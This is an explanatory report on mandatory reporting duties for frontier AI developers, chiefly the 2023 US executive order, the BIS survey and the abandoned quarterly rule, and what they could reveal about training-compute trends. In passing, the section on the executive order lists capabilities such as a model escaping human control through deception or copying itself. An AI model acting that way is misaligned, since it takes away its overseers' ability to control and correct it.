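# Mandatory reporting by frontier AI developers as a source of government data on AI trends

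## What governments want to measure and what a reporting duty can supply

Mandatory reporting by frontier AI developers legally requires the companies that build the largest AI models to tell a government or the public about those models and the computers behind them. The United States created such a duty by executive order in October 2023 and revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's duty has applied since August 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws.

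Officials mostly wanted these reports for safety and national security. The same reports might also show how fast AI is growing, and governments have few other first-hand sources for these figures because most leading developers no longer publish them. When several companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, only DeepSeek of China shared details of its training methods and computation, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission.

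### Training compute and computing clusters

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts gradually as it works through training data. For a language model, the data is text split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this process takes. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication.

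For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total. It appears in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for that research group's public database of AI models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same data twice, the tokens count twice. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Producing a prediction takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

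For example, the original Transformer, the 2017 design from which today's language models descend, had 213 million parameters and was trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The rule gives 6 × (2.13 × 10^8) × (7.5 × 10^9), or about 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP. Epoch AI also counted the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables, which need almost no arithmetic. An error of that size hardly matters on the scale in question, since the largest known training run that Epoch AI listed as of July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 50 million times the Transformer's total.

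This total is different from a computer's speed, which engineers give in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, one A100 would do 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. It would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, the level at which several of the American duties begin.

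Developers use computing clusters, which are sets of AI chips joined by networking fast enough for all of them to work on one job. A cluster that can do 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days at its theoretical maximum. According to Epoch AI, real training runs typically get 30–50% of the maximum, so the job would take between 23 and 39 days. The size of a cluster therefore limits how much training its owner could do in a given time. The owner may do less, since companies also use clusters to run finished models for customers.

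### What officials hope to learn

The case for counting compute is largely practical. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can work out the figure cheaply before release, and that a cloud company renting out the chips could check it without seeing the model. Compute also tends to rise with a model's abilities. They recommend that regulators use it only as a first filter to find models that deserve a closer look, because it will flag some harmless models and miss some harmful ones.

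A year later Erben and colleagues, including Heim, judged that the link between compute and ability had weakened because developers were getting more of their gains from work after pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Compute figures measure an input to AI, so a government that wants to know what the models can do also needs test results.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that ran the 2024 survey, said in a Federal Register notice (2024) that it wanted to know how many US companies were building very large models, planned to, or owned the hardware to do so. Officials could then decide whether to stimulate development or support particular kinds of model. BIS also asked about security and safety tests, since military suppliers would come to rely on these models and adversaries might steal or misuse them.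 Officials track clusters as well as existing models because a list of clusters helps to identify who could build the next one. The survey was closer to an industry census than a forecast, although BIS did want to repeat it.

California's law, SB 53, has a different purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a response to a dilemma: legislators who act before they have enough evidence may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for that evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The evidence in question is about risks and how companies manage them, and only indirectly about the scale of training.

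### Four forms of duty

The simplest form of mandatory reporting is a one-off survey that companies must by law answer. BIS sent one in January 2024. Officials can ask for as much detail as they like, but a single survey doesn't show how fast things are changing.

With recurring confidential reports, companies answer similar questions at fixed intervals. BIS proposed a quarterly version in September 2024. This form suits trend measurement best because the figures arrive on schedule, whether or not a company has a product to announce. The drawback is that people outside government never see the figures.

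In the EU, a company must notify the European Commission when a model crosses a threshold, or when the company knows that it will. Officials learn that a model has crossed the threshold and roughly when. They may also learn how much compute was used, depending on what else the notice must contain.

Published reports are open to everyone and usually come out with a new model. The three American states use this form of reporting. Bailey (*Regulating the Frontier*, American Enterprise Institute, 2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. But competitors also read published reports, so a company has good reason to leave out any commercially useful number that the law does not specifically require.

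One law can combine several of these forms. Governments also obtain information through agreements, which are harder to classify. In July 2026, Hess reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that Washington was close to finishing a voluntary scheme for evaluating models before release, but that it was unclear whether the scheme was truly voluntary.

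*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) divides the content of reporting duties into notice of large training runs, information on security, reports of large data centres and foreign cloud jobs, and safety-test results. Only the training notices and the data-centre reports bear directly on how fast the industry is growing.

### Six tests for a reporting duty

How much a duty can add to a trend depends on the answers to six questions, whichever form it takes.

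1. Who is covered? Most duties begin at a reporting threshold, an amount of training compute or cluster performance below which a company owes nothing. Some laws add a revenue test, and all of them stop somewhere at the edge of a jurisdiction.
2. Which quantities must the company report? A figure in FLOP is worth far more to a forecaster than a statement that a model lies somewhere above the threshold, and a description of safety practices contains no measure of scale at all.
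3. How often? *Domestic frontier AI regulation* puts the companies capable of frontier training runs at only a few, each making one or two such runs a year. Even a perfect system would collect a handful of model figures annually. Clusters grow between training runs, so frequent reports make more sense for them.
4. By what definition? Erben and colleagues found no standard method for measuring training compute across different kinds of model.
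5. Does anyone check? The same study suggests asking for two calculations, one from the hardware and one from the model's size and data, and investigating if they disagree. Finding a training run that a company never declared is harder, and may take customer records from cloud companies or a whistleblower.
6. Who may see the answers? The Defense Production Act, the law under which BIS ran its survey, forbids publication of such information unless the President finds that withholding it would harm national defense. Good data may exist that no outside forecaster can use.

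The fourth test causes trouble because sources differ on what counts as training compute. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. The EU AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and the computation used to generate artificial training data. BIS's proposed definition of training also included fine-tuning, while Epoch AI records it in a separate column. The choice made little difference in 2024, when Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at usually around 1% of pre-training compute. But in 2025 Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the pre-training phase.

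### Repeated measurement and truncated samples

Calculating a growth rate requires at least two measurements of the same quantity. If the largest training run used 10^25 FLOP in one year and 2 × 10^26 FLOP two years later, compute grew twentyfold, or by a factor of about 4.5 per year (the square root of 20). A trend series consists of repeated measurements of one quantity under one definition.

A change in definition can look like growth. For example, a developer's pre-training compute might quadruple in the same year that the government starts counting later training too. If later training makes up a fifth of the new total, the reported figure rises fivefold instead of fourfold. A larger error could come from how companies count operations. Chips commonly do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, which both BIS and Epoch AI count as two operations. A company that counted it as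 one would report half the compute.

The measured growth rate also depends on which models are counted. Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010 across the AI models it follows. For frontier language models since 2020, it estimates about 5 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. Over three years, 4.4 times a year compounds to 85-fold growth and 5 times a year to 125-fold.

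Reporting thresholds bring in a further distortion. A dataset that leaves out every case below a cut-off is a truncated sample, and its average can mislead badly. Here is an invented industry of three companies, each of which quadruples its training compute in a year, under a duty that begins at 10^26 FLOP:

| | Year 1 (FLOP) | Year 2 (FLOP) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 | 4× |
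| Company B | 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 4× |
| Company C | 1 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 4× |
| Average of all three | 8 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 4× |
| Average of those that must report | 2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.3× |

In year 2, company B enters the sample just above the cut-off and pulls down the average. The reported average therefore grows by a factor of 2.3, although every company grew fourfold. The number of reporting companies also doubles, although no company has entered the industry. The largest reported figure still shows the correct fourfold growth. A threshold-based duty can therefore in principle track the top of the industry, provided that the law covers the leading company and requires it to report a number, but it is a poor guide to the industry as a whole.

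Datasets compiled by outsiders are also incomplete. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds well below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the number of published models could easily be four times its projection. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which catalogues clusters from public evidence, covers an estimated 10–20% of their total performance worldwide. Mandatory reporting could fill many of these gaps, at least above its threshold, because companies cannot simply decline to answer.

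### Timeline, October 2023 to January 2027

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs *Executive Order 14110* (2023), printed in the Federal Register, which directs the Commerce Department to require reports on large models and clusters.
- 26 January 2024: BIS issues its compulsory survey. Three days later Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, covers the start of reporting.
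- 11 September 2024: BIS proposes quarterly reports in the Federal Register.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes the 2023 order, and a further order in the Federal Register (2025) tells officials to review every action taken under it.
- 2 August 2025: The EU's duties on general-purpose models begin to apply, including notification, as set out in the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.
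- 1 January 2026: California's SB 53 takes effect.
- 6 July 2026: Governor JB Pritzker signs Illinois's SB 315, modelled on the California and New York laws, as Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.
- 2 August 2026: The European Commission starts enforcing its rules on AI models, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).
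- 9 October 2026: A White House task force tells all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that it named no penalties.
- 1 January 2027: New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect.

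## The 2023 US executive order and the compulsory survey of January 2024

Executive Order 14110 dealt with AI across the federal government, from hiring to health care. In section 4.2, President Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters to report to the government. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent out its survey 88 days after the order.

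### What developers had to report

The duty applied to any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or had shown an intent to develop one. The order defined this as a model that was trained on broad data, usually without human labelling, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked in a wide range of contexts (Federal Register, 2023). The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

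These companies had to tell the government about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated threats;
- who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected those;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, was responsible for writing guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities, use software to influence events, or copy itself.

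The list does not mention training compute. The phrase "ongoing or planned activities" related to training is broad enough that BIS could ask for it, but a company could arguably have met the order's wording without giving a figure in FLOP. The order was more specific about clusters. Owners had to report the location and total computing power of each one.

### The interim thresholds

A definition based on dangerous abilities is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet. The order required the Commerce Department to set technical conditions that would trigger the reporting duty, and it supplied interim ones. These covered any model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations, which are arithmetic on whole numbers, meant that a company could not avoid the duty by changing the number format its chips used.

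For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. A thousand of Nvidia's A100 chips running at full speed would reach it in under four days, so it could have applied to much smaller developers. It is unclear whether the January survey covered these developers, because BIS wrote in its September 2024 Federal Register notice that it would deal with biological models in a separate survey.

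In the same notice, BIS said that all or virtually all models then in use were below the 10^26 threshold, so companies surveyed eight months earlier can have had little or nothing above it to report except plans. Plans can give a government early warning, but they are hard to use as trend data because a company may delay, enlarge or cancel a training run.

Section 4.2 also covered foreign developers, most of whom would not be reached by a duty on American companies. It directed Commerce to propose a rule requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This provision relied on the president's emergency economic powers, while the duties on developers and cluster owners relied on the Defense Production Act.

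### The power to run industry studies

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its best-known powers let the government require manufacturers to fill its orders first and pay for new production capacity. The less familiar Section 705 lets the president require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

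Earlier orders had delegated this power to Commerce, which passed it to BIS. A typical BIS survey asks the companies in one industry about employment, supply chains, finances, production and research, often because the Defense Department or another agency wants the information. Commerce could therefore send AI companies a binding questionnaire within 90 days, without a new law or regulation.

Thea Kendler, then BIS's assistant secretary for export administration, told senators in July 2024 that this power, which authorizes the bureau's industry studies, would expire on 30 September 2025 unless Congress renewed it. Her testimony is in the published record of that hearing, the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls* (2026).

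The consequences for a company that refused to answer were less clear. At a House hearing in March 2024, Representative William Timmons, who understood the Act to carry criminal penalties, asked two witnesses whether a chief executive or board members could go to jail. Neither could tell him, according to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024).

### What officials announced and what they received

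Most early statements about the survey concern the demand for information. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described it in January 2024 at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. According to a summary of her remarks by the law firm Akin Gump, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), the administration was preparing to require companies to disclose models trained with a large amount of computing power, together with their safety testing.

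BIS dates the survey to Friday, 26 January. The following Monday, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed among the administration's achievements that it had used the Act to compel developers to report "vital information, especially AI safety test results". This is good evidence that BIS had sent the questions, but only a weekend had passed, so it is hardly evidence that developers had answered them.

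Officials may have approached some companies informally before sending the survey. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, told the House hearing he had heard of a request to some companies in mid-December 2023. His account was second-hand, and BIS's own date is more reliable for the formal survey.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the January exercise a "pilot survey" in its press release of 9 September, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). In a notice two days later, BIS wrote that it had collected information through the survey, and explained what the proposed rule would mean for companies that had already submitted complete answers. The notice shows that at least some companies had done so, but not whether all of them had.

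The fullest official statement is one sentence in the Commerce Department's October 2024 press release, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*. It states that companies had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and the large clusters they possessed that were capable of such training. The press release celebrates the department's own work, but the claim is specific and consistent with what BIS had written a month earlier, so it is reasonable to conclude that Commerce obtained data on all three subjects.

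It is unclear how much data the survey produced, because BIS did not publish the questionnaire or the number of companies that received it. Chilson had heard that officials were asking for "quite a lot", including sensitive information, but could give no details. The closest available figure is the September notice's estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. This isn't the number of recipients, because BIS sent the survey to companies that were planning such models as well as to those already developing them.

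The estimate is also strangely vague for an agency that had just surveyed the industry. If companies had reported any cluster above the threshold, the true number could not have been zero. To support its statement that virtually no existing model passed 10^26 operations, BIS cited a public dataset of independent estimates from Epoch AI in its rulemaking, even though it had the legal power to demand the figures from developers. Either the survey had not settled the point or BIS could not use the answers in public.

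No results from the survey appear in the September notice or in the press releases from BIS and Commerce. A search of Commerce, White House and congressional publications found no audit or government report that uses the answers. Congress had opportunities to ask about the survey. No one from the administration testified at the House hearing, so its chair, Nancy Mace, asked four outside experts whether Commerce was acting on the order at all. Kendler appeared before the Senate committee, but her opening statement covered BIS's surveys only in general terms, and the online text of the hearing omits her written answers to senators' questions. Senator Ted Cruz objected to the reporting duty in a letter to Raimondo, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published in July. He complained that some officials who might see companies' secrets had close ties to the leading developers, but his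 questions were all about staffing.

### Why the answers are secret

Section 705(d) of the Act bans publishing survey answers, and only the president can lift the ban. BIS's regulations treat everything companies submit as confidential. Kendler called the surveys "highly confidential and bespoke" and said they informed export controls and other agencies' work on national security. Officials could therefore have used the answers to the AI survey without anyone outside government knowing.

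Agencies that collect business data often get around such rules by publishing totals, but that works badly in an industry this small. If BIS published the combined training compute of two companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn its competitor's. A total that covers more companies is safer to publish, but the size of the largest single training run tracks the frontier best, and that figure always belongs to one company.

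The rule also does not protect the reported data from theft. Mace pointed out at the House hearing that hackers had broken into Raimondo's email account the year before. She also quoted John Villasenor, a Brookings Institution fellow, who had warned that a government register of AI computing sites could become a target list for foreign spies and saboteurs. More detailed reports would be more useful for measuring the industry, but their theft would also do more damage.

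### Whether the Act reached this far

Critics of the order argued that Biden had used a law about production to regulate a technology. Chilson gave the House subcommittee three reasons. First, the Act deals with threats to the supply of things the country needs for its defense, and the United States already led the world in supplying AI. Second, even if there had been a shortage, requiring companies to report would not have increased the supply of AI. Third, the decision belonged to Congress, which had 28 AI bills before it. The attorneys general of 20 states had made a similar argument in a letter to Raimondo the month before.

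The argument about production is stronger against the Act's powers over contracts and subsidies than against its power to collect information, since a study of an industry need not increase its output. Representative Tim Burchett asked whether the government had ever used the Act to extract information from companies. Neither Chilson nor Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, could name an earlier case, although BIS had long surveyed defense industries under the same section of the Act.

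Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, accepts that the information power is broadly worded. But the president may use it only as far as is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the Act, and she reads this as a real limit, requiring that the information help to secure goods and services for the national defense. The Act's definition of national defense includes military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. She writes that past presidents mostly used the Act for tangible shortages, from strategic minerals in the 1950s to ventilators in the COVID-19 pandemic, and that AI, by contrast, was not scarce.

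Mehra adds two arguments from case law. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court looked for a clear connection between an executive order and the purpose of the law it relied on. Under the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, judges should hesitate to read powers of great economic or political significance into a law's general wording. She concedes that courts have mostly applied the doctrine to agency regulations, and that she has no dollar figure for what the reporting would have cost.

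Mehra's case is weaker on the purpose of the reports. She cites aims such as labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination, which were the order's aims for AI policy in general. Section 4.2 states its own purpose, to ensure the continuous availability of "safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. Mehra also thinks courts would probably let a president require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries. She therefore objects more to Biden's reasons and the breadth of his demands than to compulsory reporting itself.

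BIS made the government's case in its September notice. It said that makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, surveillance equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI, that larger models could improve all these products, and that other countries are building such models into their own forces. The Act links the international competitiveness of American industry to its ability to support the national defense. On this view, the survey sought the information that any study of the industrial base is meant to collect.

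The order's defenders at the House hearing relied more on political arguments. Representative Gerald Connolly said that Congress had left a vacuum, since none of the 28 bills had become law. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution agreed that Biden had turned to the Act because Congress had not legislated. Congress's inaction may explain why Biden used the Act, but it doesn't show that the Act allowed him to do so.

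BIS has the stronger argument under the wording of section 705 for a single survey, because asking who is building large models, and with what hardware, looks very much like an industry study. The order's demand for safety information "on an ongoing basis" is harder to defend, because regular reports on a product's risks start to look like regulation. No court had ruled on the question by the time the order was revoked.

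Chilson also objected that a company might deliberately keep its training below the threshold to avoid reporting. Nobody has shown that any company did this, and few would have faced the choice in early 2024, when 10^26 operations was far above what existing models had used. As models grew, though, a cluster of training runs just under the threshold would have been hard to distinguish from a real slowdown.

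### Revocation

Donald Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal the order, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended Biden's instruction to Commerce but did not change section 705, so BIS kept its power to survey AI companies for as long as Congress kept that part of the Act in force. The companies' answers also remained confidential under the Act.

There is no public account of whether Commerce kept the answers, destroyed them or passed them to another agency. If they survive, they are a single snapshot from early 2024 rather than a trend series. Officials could still compare the plans companies reported then with the models they later trained, to judge how reliable developers' forecasts of their own growth are.

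## The 2024 Commerce proposal for quarterly reports and its abandonment

On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a rule (89 Fed. Reg. 73612) that would have followed its January survey with quarterly reports from companies. BIS never issued a final version, so no company had to file a report under it. The proposal was still a serious attempt to design recurring reports.

### Who would have had to report

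The duty applied to any "covered U.S. person", which meant any US citizen or permanent resident, anyone else located in the country, and any organization formed under American law, including its foreign branches. Universities, research centres and non-profits counted as well as businesses. The rule did not cover developers incorporated abroad, such as DeepSeek. Read literally, it also excluded American companies' separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries.

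Almost none of these people would have had to report to BIS. The requirement would have applied only to those who carried out one of two "applicable activities", or planned to within six months. These were conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a computing cluster above a set speed.

The first trigger was ambiguous because BIS counted fine-tuning as training but did not say whether a company should add successive stages together. For example, a developer might have used 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 4 × 10^25 on later fine-tuning, which would exceed the threshold only if the two were combined. This ambiguity would have mattered more as developers put more of their compute into later stages.

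### The quarterly cycle

Companies had to email BIS a notice on four fixed dates a year, each looking six months ahead:

| Notice due | Covers activities planned up to |
|---|---|
| 15 April | 15 October |
| 15 July | 15 January |
| 15 October | 15 April |
| 15 January | 15 July |

After receiving a company's notice, BIS would send it detailed questions, which the company would have 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found the response incomplete, the company would have 14 days to send a revised one, and BIS could keep asking for revisions until it was satisfied. For questions that clarified an earlier answer, the limit would be seven days, though a company could ask for more time. Companies that had already answered the January survey in full would only have to report what had changed since.

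A company that stopped doing anything reportable would have had to affirm to BIS, for each of the next seven quarters, that it had no applicable activities. This would have helped anyone building a trend series tell a true zero from a missing answer. But a company that had never crossed a threshold would have filed nothing, so BIS could not have distinguished a developer just below the threshold from one far below it, or from one that was ignoring the rule.

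### What the notices left out

The proposed quarterly notice could be very brief. A company had to identify its applicable activities, but it did not have to state the amount of training compute, a starting date or the speed of a cluster. Nearly all the data a forecaster would want depended on the follow-up questions, which BIS never published.

BIS committed to four topics for those questions, which closely follow the 2023 executive order's requirements for developers. The order's separate requirement to report the location and computing power of each cluster appears in the preamble, but not among the four topics. BIS could add other topics, and it probably would have asked for this information. Still, the proposal did not require BIS to ask the same question in the same words each quarter, which is necessary for a trend series.

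A public comment from the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents nearly 400 companies that publish information or make software, gives some idea of what BIS had asked in its first survey. In *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), SIIA asked BIS to revise several parts of "the survey", including a set of benchmarks (standard tests) for a model's general performance, questions about evaluations for dangerous capabilities, the idea of a "pause" in development or deployment, and the role of outside evaluators. The letter is only indirect evidence because it does not quote the questionnaire. If BIS had carried the benchmark questions into the quarterly reports, it would have had a record of what models could do as well as how much compute went into them.

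That would have fitted the purpose officials gave in public. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, Thea Kendler described the plan as "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier of AI research". But SIIA itself warned that developers could game benchmarks, and it expected the field to replace its preferred ones over time. Scores from different benchmarks in 2025 and 2026 would not give a growth rate.

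### How many companies and how much work

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It also estimated that the survey would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. If 15 companies shared that time evenly, each would spend about 83 hours per quarter, or roughly two weeks of one person's full-time work.

The trade associations that commented all did this division and considered the result too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) treated 333 hours as the most BIS expected any company to spend. It is actually the least, since a fixed total of 5,000 hours spread over five companies would be 1,000 hours each. The Chamber argued more persuasively that the work would involve the teams that run computing infrastructure, build models, evaluate and red-team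 them, and forecast customers' future need for compute, with lawyers supporting all of them. Two weeks looks optimistic for that many people, but even several times as much would be a modest cost for companies able to train models on this scale.

BIS claimed that the threshold exceeded all or virtually all models in use, citing an Epoch AI post from April 2024. The post was five months old when BIS made the proposal, a long time given how fast frontier models were growing. BIS expected the number of covered companies to rise as the technology advanced, but noted that the Secretary of Commerce would update the thresholds, which might limit the increase.

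Raising the threshold would spare smaller developers the paperwork, but it would also remove them from the data. The average size of reported models would then jump even if nobody had trained a larger one. BIS could have avoided this by continuing to collect a short report from companies above the old threshold, but it did not propose doing so.

### The series the rule would have produced

Fifteen companies filing four times a year would have sent BIS at most 60 notices annually. The number of separate facts would have been much smaller, because a company making one or two frontier training runs a year would have reported the same run in several notices, first as planned and then as under way. Realistically, a year of notices might have added a handful of completed runs to the record, plus whatever companies reported about their clusters.

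That small dataset would still have had some use. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.5 per quarter (the fourth root of five). Quarterly reports would have dated each jump to within three months. Officials would also have known about runs that never led to a product, which outsiders can easily miss.

If BIS had finished the rule in time for notices on 15 April 2025, it would have completed seven rounds of reporting by October 2026. Training compute for frontier models passed 10^26 operations during that period, so the reports would have recorded when each American developer first passed that threshold.

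### Plans that officials could later score

The most unusual part of the proposal was that companies would have had to report their plans. Notices would have been quarterly and covered the next six months, so a training run planned well in advance would have appeared in two notices before it began. BIS could have seen the first plan, any revision to it, and then the outcome.

In a hypothetical case, a company plans in April to start a run of 4 × 10^26 operations in August. In July it moves the start to September. The run begins on 1 October and uses 3 × 10^26 operations. The first plan was two months too early, and the ratio of actual to planned compute is 0.75. With enough such cases, BIS could have calculated the typical delay and ratio and used them to correct the next set of plans. It could also have counted how often planned runs never happened.

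The reported plans would probably have been somewhat biased. A company unsure whether a tentative idea counted as a plan had a legal reason to report it, and the proposal set no penalty for changing its mind, so companies might have reported too many runs. Others, worried about leaks, might have described their plans as vaguely as BIS would accept. A consistent bias is fairly easy to correct once there is a record of outcomes. The small number of cases would have been a harder problem. With perhaps ten plans a year that could be checked against outcomes, it would have taken several years to estimate the error with any confidence, and companies' reporting habits could have changed in that time.

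Six months is also a short horizon. At fivefold annual growth, compute rises by a factor of about 2.2 in half a year, which anyone can project from past models. The plans would have been most informative when they departed from the trend, for example if three large developers postponed their next run in the same quarter. Outsiders might not notice such a slowdown until the expected models failed to appear. The Chamber's list of the staff involved also suggests that companies would have used their internal forecasts of demand for compute to answer BIS.

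### What the commenters wanted

BIS took public comments, under docket number BIS-2024-0047, until 11 October 2024. Three trade associations commented on the last day: SIIA, the Chamber, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include internet, computer and telecommunications companies. None opposed compulsory reporting in principle, and their main request was for less frequent reports.

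CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) proposed that companies report once or twice a year and have 60 days, instead of 30, to answer follow-up questions. SIIA also suggested reporting once or twice a year, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted annual reports only. CCIA added that BIS itself would struggle to review so much material every quarter.

The associations had a reasonable case for less frequent reports on completed training runs. Developers carry out so few that BIS would have lost little by hearing about them every six months. It would have lost more information about developers' plans. If notices came every six months, each plan would appear only once before its run began, and BIS could no longer see revisions. If notices came once a year and still covered only the next six months, BIS would hear nothing in advance about activities in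 the other half of the year. None of the associations suggested lengthening the six-month window to compensate.

All three also asked whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster or model that it had already described. The proposal's wording supports their complaint, since "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of a cluster sounds like a single event rather than years of operation. CCIA proposed letting companies affirm that an earlier activity was continuing. Forecasters would lose no information as long as companies still reported any expansion.

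CCIA and SIIA both asked BIS to set a consistent method for counting training compute, which would probably have improved the system. Both pointed to principles from the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by leading AI developers. According to SIIA, the Forum's members agreed on these principles after the January survey went out, so companies may have counted compute differently when they answered it. Regulators should be careful about letting an industry choose how it is measured, but for tracking a growth rate, it matters more that companies use the same method than that the method is perfect.

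The other request was about security. BIS planned to receive notices by email. SIIA objected that people often encrypt an attachment and then send the password in a separate email, so an intruder who got into the inbox would have both. It preferred an online portal like the one the government's cybersecurity agency uses for software suppliers, with the data kept in an isolated system. SIIA's objection was strong, given how sensitive the data was. All three associations also wanted assurance that nobody could obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests.

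They agreed less on how fixed the questions should be. CCIA asked BIS to develop a standard questionnaire through open consultation and keep it predictable but somewhat flexible. SIIA put more emphasis on revising the questions as the science of testing developed and on letting companies give open-ended answers. Such answers may well describe a company's safety practices better, but they are hard to compare from quarter to quarter.

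In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also a think tank, wanted BIS to hear from more people. Its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* recommended a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and third parties, and a larger role for outside evaluators and civil society groups. These suggestions address a weakness in the proposal, which relied on companies to declare their own activities and included no independent check for training runs they failed to report.

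### How the proposal lapsed

Federal agencies list the rules they are working on in the Unified Agenda, which normally appears twice a year. An entry records an agency's stated intention and has no legal force. The law firm Fenwick's *Access Control and Emerging Tech Remain Top Priorities in BIS Regulatory Agenda* reported that an earlier edition listed the reporting rule, with the proposal expected in late summer or early autumn. BIS published the proposal within that period.

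By the end of 2024 the rule had moved to the "Final Rule Stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). BIS planned to issue a final rule next, but had not necessarily written one. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal year 2025 did not include the rule among BIS's four most important upcoming actions, which were rules on connected vehicles, peptide synthesizers, foreign military and intelligence users, and crime controls.

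BIS based the proposal's legal authority partly on the 2023 executive order, along with the Defense Production Act and an older order that delegates the Act's powers. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the rule but did not automatically withdraw the proposal.

The next agenda, published in September 2025, still listed the rule at the final stage (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls*, 2025), so BIS had not formally dropped it eight months into the new administration. It most likely remained there because nobody had removed it. The same agenda included a rule on brain-computer interfaces and another on ending certain trade investigations, both of which BIS later withdrew.

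*Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026), a law firm's summary of the next agenda, lists those withdrawals but does not include the reporting rule among the pending, completed or withdrawn rules. The omission is weak evidence either way, because the summary covers only regulations that affect international trade. The Department of Commerce's statement of priorities for fiscal year 2026 is somewhat more informative. It lists BIS's most important actions as those on AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones. It also mentions planned changes to the set of regulations that the reporting rule would have amended, but the only example it gives is the copper tariffs.

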